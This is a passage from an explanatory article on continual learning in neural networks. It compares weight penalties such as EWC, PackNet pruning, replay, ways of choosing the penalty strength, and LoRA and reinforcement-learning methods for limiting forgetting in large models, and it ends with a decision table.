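Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give some evidence that it is better to constrain a network's behaviour than its weights. They fine-tuned a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. The change in weights, weighted by Fisher information as in EWC, explained 58% of the variation in forgetting. The change in outputs, measured by KL divergence on the new task, explained 96%, and 71% in their language models.

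Which examples to store should depend on how the distribution drifts. Buzzega and colleagues use reservoir sampling, which gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the store. After 50,000 examples, a store of 1,000 would hold about 2% of the examples from each period. This suits distributions that return, but if the drift is a random walk, a window of recent data is likely to work better. New data also need a large enough share of training, which is why giving half the tokens to the current month worked better in TiC-LM than giving every month an equal share.

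### How PackNet keeps tasks apart

A trained network can often lose more than half its weights with little loss of accuracy. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, use this to fit several tasks into one network by repeating a cycle:

1. Train the free weights on the new task.
2. Prune the network by setting the smallest 50% or 75% of those weights in each layer to zero.
3. Retrain the surviving weights briefly to recover the lost accuracy.
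4. Freeze the survivors permanently and leave the pruned weights free for the next task.

In PackNet, the next task can use the frozen weights but can't change them. A mask records which task each weight belongs to, and when the system runs an old task, it switches off all the weights that later tasks added, so the old task gives exactly the same outputs as before. Nothing pulls the free weights towards earlier values, so they can change as much as the new task requires, whereas EWC restrains most weights to some degree.

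But the free weights run out as tasks are added. Mallya and Lazebnik's main network had about 134 million weights and was first trained on ImageNet. Pruning half of them left 67 million for the second task, 50 million for the third and about 37 million for the fourth. At that rate, ten added tasks would leave fewer than 4 million free.

Accuracy falls well before then. The error rate for identifying types of car was 16.0% when cars were the first task added, 18.3% when they were second and 19.9% when they were third. Mallya and Lazebnik suggest adding the hardest or least related task first, which is possible only if the developer can choose the order.

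PackNet takes about 1.5 times as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning. A network holding four tasks took up 595 MB, compared with 2,173 MB for four separate networks. However, it can't do all four in one pass, so the building-site system would have to process each image once for hats and vests and again for footwear. PackNet suits a handful of distinct tasks, but it is a poor choice for monthly updates because each one would use up weights to preserve a version of the model that may never be needed again.

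### Choosing the penalty strength

Researchers often choose λ by final average accuracy over all tasks, which favours retention, as it did in Continual World. Suppose that, with twenty tasks, a stronger penalty raises accuracy by 2 points on each of the nineteen old tasks and lowers it by 20 points on the newest. The average rises by 0.9 points, so researchers using this criterion would choose the stronger penalty.

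Steady drift makes this worse. Take the one-parameter model with a steady trend and a constant penalty, and suppose the developer averages the error over the current period and the four before it. Once the lag has settled, these are the squared errors in units of $v^2$:

| λ/h | Average over the last five periods | Current period | Next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fine-tuning) | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
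| 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 16 |

The developer would choose λ = 2h, which makes the error on the next period nine times as large as with fine-tuning. If the next period counted as much as the five-period average, the best choice would be λ = 0.5h. The developer should therefore decide how to weight past and future performance before looking at any results.

Cha and Cho (2024) explain in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* that this way of tuning is also unrealistic. Researchers train on the whole sequence of tasks many times, pick the best settings, and report their performance on the same sequence. A deployed model goes through its data once, so nobody can go back and change the settings for the first task after seeing the results on the twentieth.

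Cha and Cho instead tune on one data set and evaluate on another with the same number of tasks and classes. They tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method, ran each combination with five class orders, and did more than 8,000 experiments. Several of the newest methods did well on the tuning data but worse than older ones on the new data. The experiments covered methods for adding classes and did not include EWC, so they don't show how much tuning and evaluating on the same data set inflates EWC's results.

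*Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (Lee, Hellan et al., 2024) compared five ways of tuning replay methods on common image benchmarks and found none consistently better. Tuning on the first task alone did about as well as tuning on the whole sequence and took much less computation. With ten settings and twenty tasks, it takes roughly 30 rounds of training on a task instead of 200.

The first task can't help with choosing EWC's λ, because there is no earlier solution to protect until the second task begins. Even ten tasks, like the ten months TiC-LM uses for tuning, may not be enough, because the lag can take longer to build up. In the one-parameter model with λ = 9h, the learner is about six periods behind the optimum after ten periods and eventually falls nine behind.

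*Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) describes the compromise of splitting the data stream into one part for tuning and another for final training and evaluation. When the data drifts, the tuning part should come first and be long enough for the lag to appear. If that isn't possible, a weak penalty is the safer choice when future performance matters most.

### How to compare methods fairly

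A useful comparison needs more than one average:

1. Save the model after every task or period, test each saved version on all of them, past and future, and report the full matrix.
2. Run fine-tuning with the same data and training time, to isolate the effect of the penalty.
3. Train a separate model from scratch on each task, to find out whether earlier training helped.
4. Test the unchanged old model on the new data. If the updated model is no better there, the update may not have been worth making.
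5. Repeat everything with several random seeds and task orders. Shuffling dated data would destroy the drift, so start the sequence at different dates instead.
6. Try a wide range of λ, including zero, and plot the backward score against the forward score for each value.

The plot should use zero-shot scores if the model must work on new data immediately, and learning-speed scores if it will train on that data first. Running each method under different settings gives a curve instead of a single point. Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods this way, training dozens of models and looking at the best combinations each method could reach. The comparison should also include memory and training time.

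### Updating large models

Developers of large models face the same trade-off, but they have other ways to limit change. One is to lower the rank of a LoRA correction, which acts somewhat like a stronger penalty. In the simplified networks of *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026), raising the rank improved transfer to the second task but increased forgetting of the first. The improvement in transfer levelled off as the rank approached the number of independent features in the second task. The configured rank can be misleading, however, because *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) finds that ordinary LoRA training often uses far less than the configured rank, especially when that rank is high.

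Adding a penalty to LoRA can improve retention with little loss on the new task. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model on mathematics with two penalty strengths. Compared with plain LoRA, the strength chosen for retention raised the score on older abilities by 4.0 points and lowered the mathematics score by 0.8. The strength chosen for learning raised the score on older abilities by 2.6 points and the mathematics score by 0.5. Both differences in mathematics were smaller than the reported margins of error. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* reports a clearer trade-off, in which plain LoRA generally learned new tasks best and EWC-LoRA best balanced learning with retention.

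On-policy reinforcement learning also limits change. It trains the model on its own answers and reinforces the rewarded ones, which must be answers the model already gives sometimes, so it tends to find a solution close to the old behaviour. In three language tasks and one robot task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that it caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at the same level of new learning, even with no penalty. In their digit experiment, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the correct labels closest to the network's old behaviour, so the choice of training data seems to matter more than the algorithm.

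However, reinforcement learning needs a reward and, according to *TSRL* (2026), usually much more interaction data. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) avoids needing a reward by using the model itself, with a demonstration in its prompt, as the teacher. This improved both new learning and retention compared with supervised fine-tuning.

Hu and colleagues tested EWC on a robot model trained with LoRA and on-policy reinforcement learning on three sets of tasks from LIBERO. They averaged the scores over three runs and measured forward transfer zero-shot.

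| Task set | Final success: fine-tuning | EWC | Forward transfer: fine-tuning | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 81.2% | 66.1% | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Objects | 93.2% | 82.6% | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| Long tasks | 89.8% | 86.6% | 0.5 | 3.0 |

Neither method forgot more than about one point, so EWC had almost no forgetting to prevent. Its final success was lower mostly because it learned less, but its zero-shot forward transfer was higher on two of the three sets.

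The size of the deficit is weak evidence of how well EWC can perform at its best. A weak enough penalty would match fine-tuning, so the 15-point gap on the first set means that the search over λ didn't go low enough. Hu and colleagues tried only values within a factor of ten of the one in the original paper.

Fine-tuning's success also depended on the rest of the set-up. On the first task set, forgetting rose from 0.3 points to 79 when supervised learning replaced reinforcement learning, and to 41 when LoRA was removed. Raising the LoRA rank from 32 to 512 increased forgetting only to 0.6 points, so the theoretical drawback of a higher rank didn't appear here.

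In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much more forgetting than Hu and colleagues did. They trained image-and-text models on five varied tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. With GSPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1% when tested on each task just after learning it, but only 55.9% after learning all five. The variety of tasks may explain the difference, since Hu and colleagues' robot tasks had much more in common.

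A KL penalty on the new task's data consistently reduced new learning across three model sizes, without a consistent gain in final accuracy. Luo and colleagues argue that it constrains behaviour on the wrong inputs. They prove that the loss of reward on an old task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{H D}{2}},$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $D$ is the average KL divergence per token on the old task's inputs. Divergence on new inputs is a good substitute only if the tasks are similar. This may be why *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between forgetting and KL divergence, weaker than the results of Shenfeld and colleagues would suggest.

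The paper's own method, CPO, is a weight penalty that needs no old data. It protects the weights that moved most during earlier tasks and penalises the absolute size of any further change. CPO averaged 69.7% just after learning and 67.3% at the end, so it cut forgetting sharply while reducing new learning by only 0.4 points. Protecting randomly chosen weights instead gave a final average of 56.2%, and using a squared penalty gave 57.4%. A squared penalty barely resists small changes, which can add up over many weights, whereas an absolute penalty resists them as strongly as large ones.

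CPO is the best recent evidence that a weight penalty can preserve old tasks without holding back new ones. It may also help with other tasks. On eleven outside benchmarks, the model averaged 64.3% after CPO, compared with 59.5% before this training and 50.9% after GSPO. But Luo and colleagues didn't report zero-shot scores on later tasks in the sequence or test CPO on steadily drifting data.

### Decision table

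| Situation | Try first | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only new data matter, and they follow a trend | Fine-tuning | Old abilities may disappear |
| Only new data matter, and they fluctuate | Fine-tuning, then a weak penalty or replay of several periods | The model will lag if a trend begins |
| Old distributions return, and old data may be stored | Replay, with about half of training on new data | Storage, privacy and extra computation |
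| Old distributions return, and the system knows the task | A saved copy or LoRA correction for each task, or PackNet if one network must hold them all | Storage, or limited capacity |
| Old distributions return, but there is no stored data or task identity | A weak weight penalty or LwF | Slower learning, and λ is hard to choose |
| All data are available, and computation is cheap | Periodic retraining, with fine-tuning in between | Highest cost, and old data may count too much |
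| A large pretrained model, with a reward available | LoRA and on-policy reinforcement learning, adding a penalty only if the model forgets | More interaction data, and forgetting when tasks vary widely |
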